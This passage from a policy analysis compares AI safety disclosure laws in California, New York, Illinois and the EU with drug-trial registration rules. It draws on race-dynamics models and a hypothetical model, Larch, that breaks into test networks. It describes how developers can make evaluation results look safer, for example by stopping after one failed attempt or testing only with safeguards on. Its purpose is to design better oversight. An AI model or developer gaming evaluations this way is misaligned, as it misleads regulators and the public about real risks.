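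The laws also set no deadline for restoring redacted passages. A trade secret about a model may be worth little after two years, once several competitors have overtaken the model, but the developer can keep the passage redacted indefinitely.

Illinois will check redactions indirectly by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The auditor can read the unredacted documents, but the company may forbid copying and note-taking and require the auditor to work on its premises. The company must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The state agency and the attorney general also get the report subject to redactions. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), no other state requires such an audit. The New York State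 Legislature's *S. 10373*, a bill on independent verification, would have the regulator decide which redactions are permissible in the published summaries.

Under the EU code, the regulator and the public get different versions of a company's model report. The AI Office receives the full version, which includes all the relevant evaluation results and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. It must also outline how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months. If the model materially changes the risk landscape, the company must explain why, for example because it uses a new architecture or a new way of improving capability. A rival would gain far more from this document than from any report that American states require companies to publish.

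Article 78 of the AI Act requires those who receive the information to keep it confidential, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Transparency Chapter* (2025) restates their duty to protect trade secrets and secure what they hold. This resembles the escrow that drug companies proposed in 2005, except that nothing triggers publication later. Signatories publish summaries of the framework and the model report only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove sensitive commercial information.

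Companies that build products on a model can get some technical documentation sooner. A signatory must have it ready before release and supply it within 14 days of a request, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The AI Office can also request it.

A signatory may send the full model report up to 15 business days late "to facilitate the placing on the market of a model". This is allowed only if the AI Office considers that the company is acting in good faith and the company submits an interim report without delay. The interim report must explain why the company considers the risks acceptable and describe any material change in the risk landscape, but it can leave out the detailed test results. The regulator could receive those results three weeks after customers receive the model. This delay is short by the standards of drug trials, and the company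 doesn't have to claim commercial harm to use it.

### Can federal law override the states?

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so Congress would have to override the law by statute or a court would have to strike it down. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill.

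A year later, McDonald Hopkins' *Big tech, meet big oversight* still described federal action on AI regulation as absent. The accord Trump signed with six technology companies in September 2026 is voluntary, the Associated Press reported, and does not displace state law. New York's transparency section was still due to take effect on 1 January 2027 when Public.Law last verified its page *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*, on 24 October 2026.

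Under the state laws, developers may be able to meet state requirements by following federal rules. California and New York may accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting standard that is at least substantially equivalent to their own, but this would not affect release reports. Illinois's provision is broader, because a developer that meets a designated federal standard counts as complying with the whole Act, to the extent that it meets that standard. The standard must cover incident reports and independent audits, but Illinois does not expressly require it to include a public report at release. If Congress required audits but not release reports, developers could argue that they no longer had to publish release reports under Illinois law.

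### GPT-6 Astra, August to September 2026

OpenAI disclosed a dangerous ability in its model GPT-6 Astra in stages, and the law set a deadline only for the last stage. On 7 August 2026, the company said it could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached "Critical", the highest cybersecurity level in its own framework, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). It confirmed that the model had reached that level on 1 September in *Path to Astra* and began releasing it to selected customers on 3 September.

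None of the four laws required the August statement. Astra was not yet available to customers, so OpenAI had not deployed it under California's definition, and the New York and Illinois laws had not taken effect. If OpenAI had assessed the catastrophic risk of using Astra internally, it had to send California a summary on its quarterly schedule, but the summary would have been confidential.

California's SB 53 forbids a developer to make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. This rule applied to OpenAI's statement of 7 August. OpenAI could legally have said nothing that day, but it could not have denied the danger if its tests suggested there was one.

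The law didn't require OpenAI to give its confirmation on 1 September either. California required OpenAI to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results by Astra's release on 3 September, assuming that the model exceeded the computing threshold, as a flagship model of 2026 almost certainly did. The summary probably had to include the Critical level, which OpenAI reserves for models that can find and exploit weaknesses in well-defended systems without human help. California counts a cyberattack as a catastrophic risk only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so the developer of a model that only made skilled hackers much faster might not have to report that ability.

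SB 53 also requires a large developer to comply with its own published framework. If a developer promises in its framework to announce when a model reaches a certain capability level, the state can enforce that promise. Developers can therefore bind themselves to disclose earlier than the statute requires, though they can also withdraw the promise and publish the change up to 30 days later.

In Europe, OpenAI had signed the code. If it placed Astra on the EU market on 3 September, it should already have notified the AI Office of the model, and the full report was due that day. With an accepted delay, OpenAI could have sent the report as late as 24 September. None of these duties required a public announcement in August.

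A company that reached the same conclusion on 7 August but said nothing until 3 September would have met every public deadline. OpenAI chose to issue its first warning earlier, which gave governments and companies that defend computer networks 27 days to prepare.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro, March to April 2025

Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model on 25 March 2025, first to paying subscribers and developers and within days to all users of its Gemini app. It published the model card, with its safety findings, about three weeks later. According to TechCrunch's *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports* (2025), Google explained that the release was "experimental" and said it had tested the model for safety and would publish the card when it made the model generally available.

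No law set a deadline at the time. If SB 53 had applied and the model had been large enough, the card would have been due on 25 March, unless Google could show that it had released the model primarily to evaluate it. Google described experimental releases as a way to get feedback before a full launch. That argument looks weak for a product offered to every user of a popular app, because people were using the model for their own purposes. But SB 53 doesn't specify how many users a test may have, so a developer that wanted a few more weeks could call its launch a preview and wait for the state to object.

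Under the EU code, the public model card would have no fixed deadline. A developer could lawfully take about as long to give the AI Office its full test results as Google took to publish its card, provided the office had an interim report.

### What companies said about trade secrets and competition

When Google agreed to sign the EU code, Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, wrote in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025) that requirements exposing trade secrets could slow the development of AI in Europe. He did not identify any such requirement or any rival that had gained from a safety report. CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, complained that signatories would be at a disadvantage to companies that did not sign. Meta refused to sign, arguing mainly that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

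Walker's worry has some basis, since the model report must include plans and technical advances that rivals would like to see. The code limits who reads the report, but whether that is enough depends on how well the AI Office keeps secrets. A single leak could expose confidential information from several leading developers at once. The complaint about non-signatories is weaker, because they are still subject to the Act and must satisfy the AI Office.

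Anthropic made the opposite argument about competition when it endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, saying that without a legal duty, developers might cut back their safety disclosures to compete. This resembles Patel's account of drug companies caught in a prisoner's dilemma. The California legislature also claimed in its findings that transparency can "advance accountability, competition, and public trust". It offered no evidence on competition, and even when every large developer has the same duty, the others can still learn what the leader can do.

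OpenAI was more concerned with duplication. In August 2025 it asked California's governor to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. As passed, SB 53 can accept federal rules in place of its incident reports, but it has no provision for accepting the EU code. This affects when developers must disclose, because a developer following only the EU code could send its full report to a regulator and publish nothing on the day of release.

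Developers also gained confidentiality during the drafting. Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025), which examined SB 53 as it stood in August 2025, lists a provision on "internal use assessment publication". The law that the governor signed a month later requires developers only to send the state confidential summaries. Rivals could learn from an assessment of an unreleased model what the developer will sell next, so the change protects the information that developers have the strongest commercial case for keeping secret. It also removed the one provision that might have let the public learn of a dangerous ability before release. Security may have been another reason for the change, because criminals could use published assessments to decide which company's systems were worth breaking into.

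New York's original bill, the State Legislature's *A. 6453*, required a developer to publish its safety protocol before deployment with "appropriate redactions". The amended Act replaced that phrase with a list of grounds for redaction and a duty to justify each redaction. The original bill also contained a definition based on whether the owner had made reasonable efforts to keep information secret, which is the usual legal test for a trade secret. The amended Act uses the term "trade secrets" without defining it, so a developer must give a reason for each redaction but has some freedom to decide what counts as a trade secret.

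Judging by the companies' own conduct, publishing a safety summary at release probably does them little harm. The California legislature found that the major developers had made publishing their frameworks an industry practice before any law required it, and several had been publishing system cards for years. But they chose what to publish and when, so their conduct isn't good evidence of what a developer would lose by announcing a new ability while the model was still in training. None of the four laws requires developers to do that.

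## Which trial disclosure rules would work for frontier AI?

A government that wanted earlier warnings about dangerous models could copy rules that regulators have tried on drug trials. But those rules depend on facts about the drug industry, such as how long a company's secrets stay useful to its rivals, and AI developers work much faster than drug companies.

### How long does a secret last?

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from more than 50 benchmarks (standard tests) into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 held the top score for 352 days from March 2023. After that, 17 other models took the lead by June 2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. Since September 2024, the top score has risen by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI.

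Another measure is the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), estimated that the time horizon doubles every 4.2 months. Globaia, a website that charts AI progress, gives a doubling time of four months.

The table compares the main time periods in trial rules with these rates. A year is about seven times as long as a seven-week lead, and if task length doubled every four months, tasks would become eight times as long in a year.

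| Period in trial rules | Leads of seven weeks | Growth in task length | Rise in top score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days (US registration) | 0.4 | 1.1 times | 1 point |
| One year (US results) | 7 | 8 times | 14 points |
| Three years (US results with a delay certificate) | 22 | 512 times | 42 points |
| Seven years (longest former EU deferral) | 52 | About 2 million times | 98 points |

The lower rows show what would happen if the doubling continued, and are not forecasts. Seven years of doubling at this rate would take models from tasks that require an hour of work to tasks that require about a thousand years. Nobody has evidence that the trend will last that long, and Epoch's comparison covers little more than three years.

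The seven-week figure also exaggerates how often one company overtakes another, because Epoch counts models rather than companies. OpenAI's o1-mini and o1 led consecutively for a total of 194 days. Globaia, using the same index, counts 12 changes of leading company since GPT-4, so the average lead lasted about three months. Some of those changes are within the margin of error.

The time rivals take to catch up is a better guide to how long a secret stays valuable. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. The average gap in score was 8 points, which would take about seven months to close at 14 points a year. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. News of what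 a model can do therefore probably loses most of its commercial value within four to seven months. A training method may stay valuable for longer, since a rival that has matched the score another way could still use the method to save money.

News about a model's abilities also loses its value to the public quickly. Doctors can use a drug's trial results for decades, but a warning that a model can break into computer systems is most useful before criminals get that model or one like it. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software flaws in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Anthropic released its Claude Mythos Preview model. Anthropic had announced in April that the model could find such flaws by itself, and selected partners were already using it to fix their software before the public release. The surge suggests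 how much defenders can do with a few months' notice, though the timing doesn't prove that the model caused it.

Drug regulators could let companies delay disclosure by two or three years, and the results would still be useful to doctors. With AI, a delay long enough to prevent commercial harm would also remove most of the disclosure's value as a warning. A rule for AI therefore has to rely less on delay and more on who receives the information first.

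### Protection, risk and dates

A drug company that posts its trial results keeps its patents and its exclusive rights from the FDA, while AI developers rely more on secrecy. They can patent some methods, but a patent publishes the method, and the owner would struggle to detect a rival using it inside a private data centre. Trade secret law offers a remedy against theft, but not against a competitor that learns the method from a published report. Developers therefore have a better case than drug companies had for withholding their methods. Their case for withholding test results is weaker, because a score shows that something is possible without explaining how to do it.

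Drug trials also expose a limited group of people to most of the risk. Participants read about the known dangers and consent, and an ethics committee reviews the plan. People whose hospital or bank is attacked with the help of an AI model have not consented to that risk and may never have heard of the model. Public disclosure has to give them some of the information that a consent form gives trial participants, which is a reason to want it earlier than trial rules require.

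The start of a training run is harder to date than the start of a drug trial. When the first participant joins a trial, the clinic and the patient both have a signed form. A developer may train a model in stages, restart after a fault or build on an older model, and only its own staff see the records. The EU avoids this problem by using the amount of computing as its trigger, but the developer does that calculation itself. The public would also learn little from a run being registered at the start, since developers don't know what a model can do until they test it.

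An evaluation, meaning a planned test of what a model can do, resembles a trial more closely than a training run does. An evaluation has a question, a method and a result, so a developer could register it in advance. But a developer can repeat many evaluations in an afternoon without anyone outside the company knowing, whereas a trial takes years and involves hundreds of people.

### When rivals know each other's progress

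A drug company that learns a rival is close behind may start another trial sooner, but it still has to satisfy the regulator before it can sell a drug. An AI developer in that position might cut its safety work to stay ahead. Theorists have modelled whether knowing a rival's progress makes this more likely.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, its skill at building AI, between zero and a maximum, μ. Each team then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also its chance of success, and if it fails, it causes a disaster for everyone. Enmity (e) measures how much teams mind losing. At 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and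 at 0, a team doesn't care who wins.

The safety level each team chooses depends on what it knows about the teams' capabilities. If every team's capability is public, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. A leader with a small lead therefore takes large risks. If each of n teams knows only its own capability, a team with capability x chooses x/(en − e + 1), up to 1, so weaker teams take larger risks. If no team knows even its own capability, all choose μ/(en), up to 1. The table applies the formulas to two teams.

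| Chance of disaster | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, maximum capability 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, maximum capability 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Public knowledge of teams' capabilities makes the race more dangerous when teams strongly mind losing. If capabilities are private, a reckless team wins only if all the teams are weak, which is unlikely when skill varies widely. But if capabilities are public, even two strong teams will both cut corners when they are close. If the teams mind losing less, a smaller lead is enough to make the leader careful, so public knowledge can be safer.

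The result depends on three strong assumptions: the race has a single prize, the highest score always wins, and each team chooses its safety level only once. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes the second assumption by adding luck. In its model of two states, a parameter called decisiveness sets how much a lead in performance matters. At a decisiveness of 6, a state that is ahead by 0.1 has about a 65 per cent chance of winning, and one ahead by 0.5 has about a 95 per cent chance. In the case the paper plots, with an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge when decisiveness is above 6 and safer when it is below 6.

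Luck changes the result because a close rival gains less by cutting corners when the outcome is uncertain, and states that know they are far apart have little reason to race. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of ignorance with the missile race of the 1950s. The United States built missiles rapidly because it believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, but by 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. In the space race, public knowledge spurred competition instead, when the launch of Sputnik in 1957 led President Eisenhower to speed up an American satellite programme that he had not treated as urgent. The researchers chose these cases to illustrate the model, so the cases are not an independent test of it.

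The top AI developers are only weeks apart, and public knowledge does the most harm in these models when competitors are close. But the lead changes hands often and has not been decisive so far, which makes public knowledge safer. Much depends on whether developers believe a final prize is near, which a benchmark index can't measure.

Teams in these models can't respond to one another's restraint, but in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the leading firm's capability moves ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. Both race when this risk is low, but when it is high enough, each can hold back, expecting the other to do the same. Secrecy undermines this restraint because a firm that can hide its progress until it releases a model can build a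 large lead before its rival reacts, so it has more reason to speed up.

Experimental evidence is thin. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) states its main claim in its title, but describes its central findings as exploratory and the race as short and stylised. Players risked only their own losses, whereas much of the harm from a real AI race would fall on others. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) treats this outside harm as a separate part of the incentive to race, since a firm leaves it out of its own calculations.

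Drug companies don't face this problem, because one company's failed trial does not destroy its competitors, and regulators don't let a company skip phase 3 to win. A trial registry that shows rivals how close they are may lead to more trials or slower ones. A similar registry for unreleased AI models might lead developers to do less safety testing, or it might help them agree to slow down. The risk of less testing is lower for reports published at release, since rivals can already test a released model, and lowest for reports that go only to a regulator.

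### Who has proposed a trial registry for AI?

Hill, of the German Research Centre for Artificial Intelligence, proposes an "AI ClinicalTrials.gov" in *Adaptive Trust Infrastructures for AI*. Companies would register new AI products and major updates before release and assess their psychological, ethical and social effects. Hill says these studies could be smaller and quicker than medical trials. High-risk systems would have to meet safety thresholds before release. The one-page outline does not specify when the public would see an entry or what a company could withhold.

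In *AI Model Registries* (2024), McKernon, Glasser and colleagues propose national government databases of frontier models, to which developers would report before public deployment. They cite the FDA's stages of drug testing as a precedent for requiring developers to pass standard assessments, but acknowledge that current evaluations can't guarantee safety. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) compared its registration proposal to the rules for securities dealers and laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. It wanted a system "tailored to protect intellectual property" that would still show governments how fast the technology was moving.

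Others have borrowed from drug trials more loosely. *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, by a physician who has worked on trials, discusses how trial methods could make AI assessments more rigorous. DIA Global Forum's *Accelerating AI Trust by Establishing Outcomes in Clinical Trials Registry* calls for a public record of good and bad results, but only for AI tools that companies use in clinical research.

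In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell of Harvard examine FDA-style approval regulation, in which a company needs a government licence that depends at least partly on experiments. They conclude that this would fit frontier AI badly if lawmakers applied it simplistically. Their criticism applies to Hill's release thresholds, because a regulator would have to know which results show that a model is safe enough. It applies much less to a register of plans and results, since the developer would still decide whether to release the model. But a register would need a definition of the models and tests it covers, and outsiders have struggled to apply the equivalent definition for trials.

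### One model under five rules

Suppose that a developer trains a model called Larch. The dates below are invented.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 February 2027 | Training begins |
| 3 May 2027 | Training ends |
| 10 May 2027 | The developer begins testing for dangerous abilities |
| 7 June 2027 | Testing ends; Larch has broken into 9 of 20 practice networks without help |
| 14 June 2027 | Staff start using Larch for their own work |
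| 13 September 2027 | The developer releases Larch to customers |

Under today's state laws, the public would get a report on 13 September, after 13 weeks of internal use. The next table applies five rules adapted from drug trials. The periods in these rules are illustrative, chosen to fit the four to seven months that rivals seem to need to catch up.

| Rule | If the developer releases Larch | If the developer shelves Larch |
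|---|---|---|
| Advance registration: a sealed test plan, opened at release or after 180 days | Notice of the plan on 10 May; plan opened on 13 September | Plan opened on 6 November 2027 |
| Prompt submission, later posting: results to a regulator within 7 days of testing, then public at release or after 180 days | Regulator sees results by 14 June; public sees them on 13 September | Public sees results on 4 December 2027 |
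| Certified delay: results public 30 days after testing, or up to 90 days later with a certificate | 7 July without a certificate; 13 September with one | 5 October 2027 at the latest |
| Event trigger: release, or the start of internal use plus 21 days | 13 September, or 5 July | Never, or 5 July |
| Redaction: a report on time with passages removed, and commercial passages restored after a year | Redacted report on 13 September; commercial passages on 13 September 2028 | Nothing, unless another rule requires a report |

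### Registering evaluations in advance

Just as a drug sponsor registers its primary outcome, the developer of Larch would register the exact model version, the tests, the instructions and tools it will give the model, the number of attempts, and the result that would count as dangerous, which might be breaking into five of the 20 networks.

A drug company hopes its trial will find an effect, while an AI developer that wants to release its model hopes its tests will find no danger. Suppose that Larch has a 20 per cent chance of breaking into the hardest network on each attempt, and that the attempts are independent. The chance of seeing no success is 80 per cent with one attempt, but about 11 per cent with ten (0.8 to the tenth power). A developer that stopped after one failed attempt could truthfully report that Larch did not break in. Registering the number of attempts in advance would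 prevent the developer from stopping at a convenient moment, but readers would still have to judge whether that number was enough.

Developers have other choices of this kind. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that some reports cover only tests of a model with its safeguards on, which can make the model look less dangerous than it would be if somebody bypassed them. The paper also notes that OpenAI changed a biology benchmark for its o3 model from multiple-choice to open-ended questions. OpenAI said this made the test harder and more realistic, and it may have been right. But readers need the details of such a change to compare scores across versions, and an advance plan would have recorded those details.

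McCaslin and colleagues wrote a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, companies and elsewhere. Developers who follow it must state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability, what evidence would overturn their conclusions, and whether they registered those conditions beforehand. The standard covers the report that accompanies a model, but doesn't create a public registry for test plans.

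Vaccaro's *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) proposes a template that could be used for entries in such a register. It is meant for behavioural research in which an AI system takes the place of a human volunteer, and she cites ClinicalTrials.gov as a precedent. To show how much researchers' choices matter, she tested language models for anchoring, the human tendency to be swayed by an irrelevant number when estimating a quantity. She ran 2,430 versions of the experiment, varying the model, the instructions, the question and other details. Depending on the version, the models showed a strong bias like that of humans, no bias, or a strong bias in the opposite direction.

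Researchers using Vaccaro's template report the exact model version, the full wording of the instructions, the rules for discarding responses and how many versions they tried while developing the experiment. They can still run unplanned analyses if they label them exploratory. This matters for AI safety because a tester may discover an unexpected ability halfway through, and a register that forbade unplanned tests would discourage developers from looking for such abilities.

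*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collects more than 100,000 published results for 5,816 models in a common format. It leaves commitments made before a test to separate registration systems, but its data show why outsiders rarely catch a selective report. Only one party had published a result for 98.2 per cent of the combinations of model and benchmark. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their results differed by more than the paper's 5 per cent threshold in 51.9 per cent of cases. Some of these differences will come from honest variations in method, which a registered plan would make visible.

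Full public registration of Larch on 10 May would reveal the model to rivals 18 weeks before its release. The developer could avoid most of this by sealing its plan and publishing only a digital fingerprint of it, a short code computed from the document that changes if anyone alters a word. Rivals would learn only that the developer was about to test something. The developer would publish the plan at release on 13 September, and anyone could check it against the fingerprint. Unlike the escrow that drug companies suggested in 2005, this would not need a trusted body to guard the details, because the developer would keep them.

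A dishonest developer could file ten sealed plans and unseal only the one that suited its results, so the rule would have to require every plan to be unsealed after 180 days. The developer could also run the tests secretly on 3 May, look at the results and write its plan a week later. Only an inspector with access to the company's computer logs could catch that. Illinois's auditors might be able to if lawmakers made it part of their job. Without inspection, registration would mainly restrain developers that are careless or under time pressure, and many may be. The burden per model would be greater for small developers, though testers should write down most of the plan's contents anyway.

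### Prompt submission with later posting

This rule resembles US delayed posting for medical devices. Under it, Larch's developer would give a regulator the full results by 14 June, a week after testing ends. The regulator would publish them at release on 13 September, or on 4 December if the developer had shelved the model.

Governments would gain 13 weeks to prepare. They could warn the makers of vulnerable software, much as Anthropic did through its own partners, and question the developer before staff came to rely on the model. Rivals would learn nothing during that time, so the rule would add little pressure to race. The public would still learn about released models as late as it does now, but would eventually learn about shelved ones too, which current laws let companies keep private forever.

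Developers would have to trust the regulator with the results of several competing companies at once. They already do in Europe, where the AI Office receives full reports by release, but submission in June would make a leak much more valuable. The regulator could reduce the risk by collecting only test results, since it can warn a software company about an attack without knowing how the developer trained Larch.

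If the disclosure deadline runs from the last test, a developer could keep postponing it by leaving testing unfinished. A minor test left open until October, for example, would delay the results for nine broken networks. US trial rules avoid this by setting the deadline from the primary completion date. The same rule could work for Larch with a registered plan. For developers without a plan, a second deadline could run from the first test, so that whatever they had found by 9 July, 60 days after testing began, would be due that day.

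The developer might also submit a vague or incomplete report, knowing that outsiders couldn't see it. When the delay ended, the regulator could post the report with its faults visible, as NIH does with trial entries, but a careless developer wouldn't be embarrassed until then. During the delay, the regulator's staff would have to read the reports closely enough to notice what was missing, and would need the power to ask for it.

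### Certified delay with an outer limit

If lawmakers copied the US trial timetable exactly, test results would come too late to serve as a warning, whether or not Larch was released. If Larch were shelved, its results would be due on 7 June 2028, and a certificate filed just before then would postpone them to June 2030. At the current rate, models could by then complete tasks 512 times as long. If Larch were released, the certificate would end 30 days later, on 13 October 2027, so customers would be using the model for a month before they saw its test results.

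A shorter version might work. The results would become public on 7 July, 30 days after testing, unless the developer certified that Larch was still planned for release and that early publication would harm it. The certificate would delay publication until release, or for 90 days at most, until 5 October. The longest possible delay would be 120 days, close to the four months by which open-weight models trail closed ones.

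This rule would most help companies with real secrets. A developer whose tests revealed a surprising jump in ability could keep it from rivals over the summer, while one with an ordinary result would have little reason to file. But developers could file a certificate for every model out of habit unless they had to explain the specific harm disclosure would cause, as drug companies must under the European courts' test. Regulators would have to judge these explanations within days, and few regulators have enough AI specialists to do that.

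A developer could extend the delay by making a small change to Larch, calling it a new model and certifying again. To prevent this, one certificate would have to cover a model and everything the developer builds on it. The registry should also reject late certificates automatically, which the US trial software failed to do.

The hardest question is whether a certificate should cover a result like Larch's. Commercial harm is a poor reason to hide a serious danger, as with Vioxx, and Larch's developer had set five networks as the danger level. Lawmakers could exclude results above that level from the delay. The developer would then have to announce by 7 July that it had an unreleased model able to break into networks. The announcement could help software companies prepare, but it could also help thieves plan to steal the model, and a rival close behind might cut its own testing to catch up.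 The developer would reduce these risks by publishing a single sentence and giving the details to the regulator. OpenAI's first warning about Astra in August 2026 shows that a developer can announce a possible danger before it releases a model.

### Release triggered by an event

Tying disclosure to an event, such as a model's release, avoids having to forecast how long a secret will last, which is useful in a field where the pace may change. However, the disclosure on approval that drug companies favoured in 2005 left out drugs that failed, and disclosure on release would leave out models that are never released. If the developer uses Larch internally for a year and then shelves it, no report is ever due.

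Drug approval is in one way a better trigger for disclosure than an AI release, because the regulator decides when it happens. The developer decides when to release Larch and whether to call an early launch a "preview". Lawmakers could partly fix this by defining release as an event that outsiders can observe, such as the first payment by an outside customer or reaching a thousand outside users.

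Internal use could trigger disclosure earlier than release would. If staff begin using Larch on 14 June and the report is due 21 days later, the public would see the report on 5 July, whether or not a release follows. This would benefit people exposed to a model that the developer is already using for its own work, perhaps with internet access. The developer would lose ten weeks of secrecy before release. It could also avoid the trigger by calling internal use "testing", and many models will move gradually from testing to internal use. A threshold based on how many staff have access, or for how long, would be easier to check than the purpose of their work.

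A rival catching up could also trigger disclosure. Once an open-weight model matches Larch's score on the registered test, the developer has little left to protect by keeping that score secret, and criminals can use the open model anyway. If open-weight models stay four months behind, counting from Larch's release, this would happen around 13 January 2028. This trigger suits details that the developer withheld at release, because the reason for withholding them would be gone. It would be a bad trigger for the first warning, which would arrive after the danger had spread. Someone outside the company would also have to run the test on both models, and the developer might dispute whether the scores were comparable.

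A law could require a report at whichever of these events came first, with a fixed date as a backstop, much like the EU database's old deferrals. Listing more events would give companies more definitions to argue about, but a developer would have to avoid every event to keep Larch secret.

### Redaction

Redaction lets a developer publish on time and withhold only the passages that need protection. In the 13 September report on Larch, the developer might remove the names of the software Larch attacked, the instructions that worked best and a description of the training method. Readers would still learn that Larch broke into nine of 20 networks.

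The reasons for these removals expire at different times. The training method is a commercial secret, and a rule could require the developer to restore that passage after a year, on 13 September 2028, unless the developer showed that the secret was still valuable. The name of a vulnerable program is dangerous until its maker has fixed the flaw, which might take weeks. Instructions for making a pathogen could stay dangerous indefinitely. This last danger is less of a problem for American trial rules, since the results of a heart drug trial rarely help anyone hurt people. A single restoration date would therefore be too late for some passages and too early for others.

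McCaslin and colleagues suggest that a developer give the dangerous details to an independent third party, such as a government AI safety institute, and include that party's statement in the report. The third party might confirm that it had read the full test, that the questions were relevant and that the published score was accurate. Readers would have to trust the third party, but they wouldn't have to rely on the developer alone, as they do under the state laws.

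The arrangement works only if the third party is independent. A consultancy that wants more work from the developer might be lenient, and a government institute might share the developer's interest in hiding a national security matter. Publishing who the third party is, who paid it and what it was not allowed to see would help readers judge its statement.

Developers could also remove embarrassing results and say that they were protecting public safety. Europe's trial database offers a partial remedy, since sponsors can't redact the fields of the registry entry. For Larch, the protected fields could be the model version, the type of ability tested, the number of attempts, the result, the level the developer had called dangerous and the dates of the tests. None of these fields would reveal how to carry out an attack or how the developer built the model. A rival would learn that Larch could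 break into nine of the 20 networks, but from 13 September it could find that out by running its own tests on Larch, unless the developer had blocked such use.
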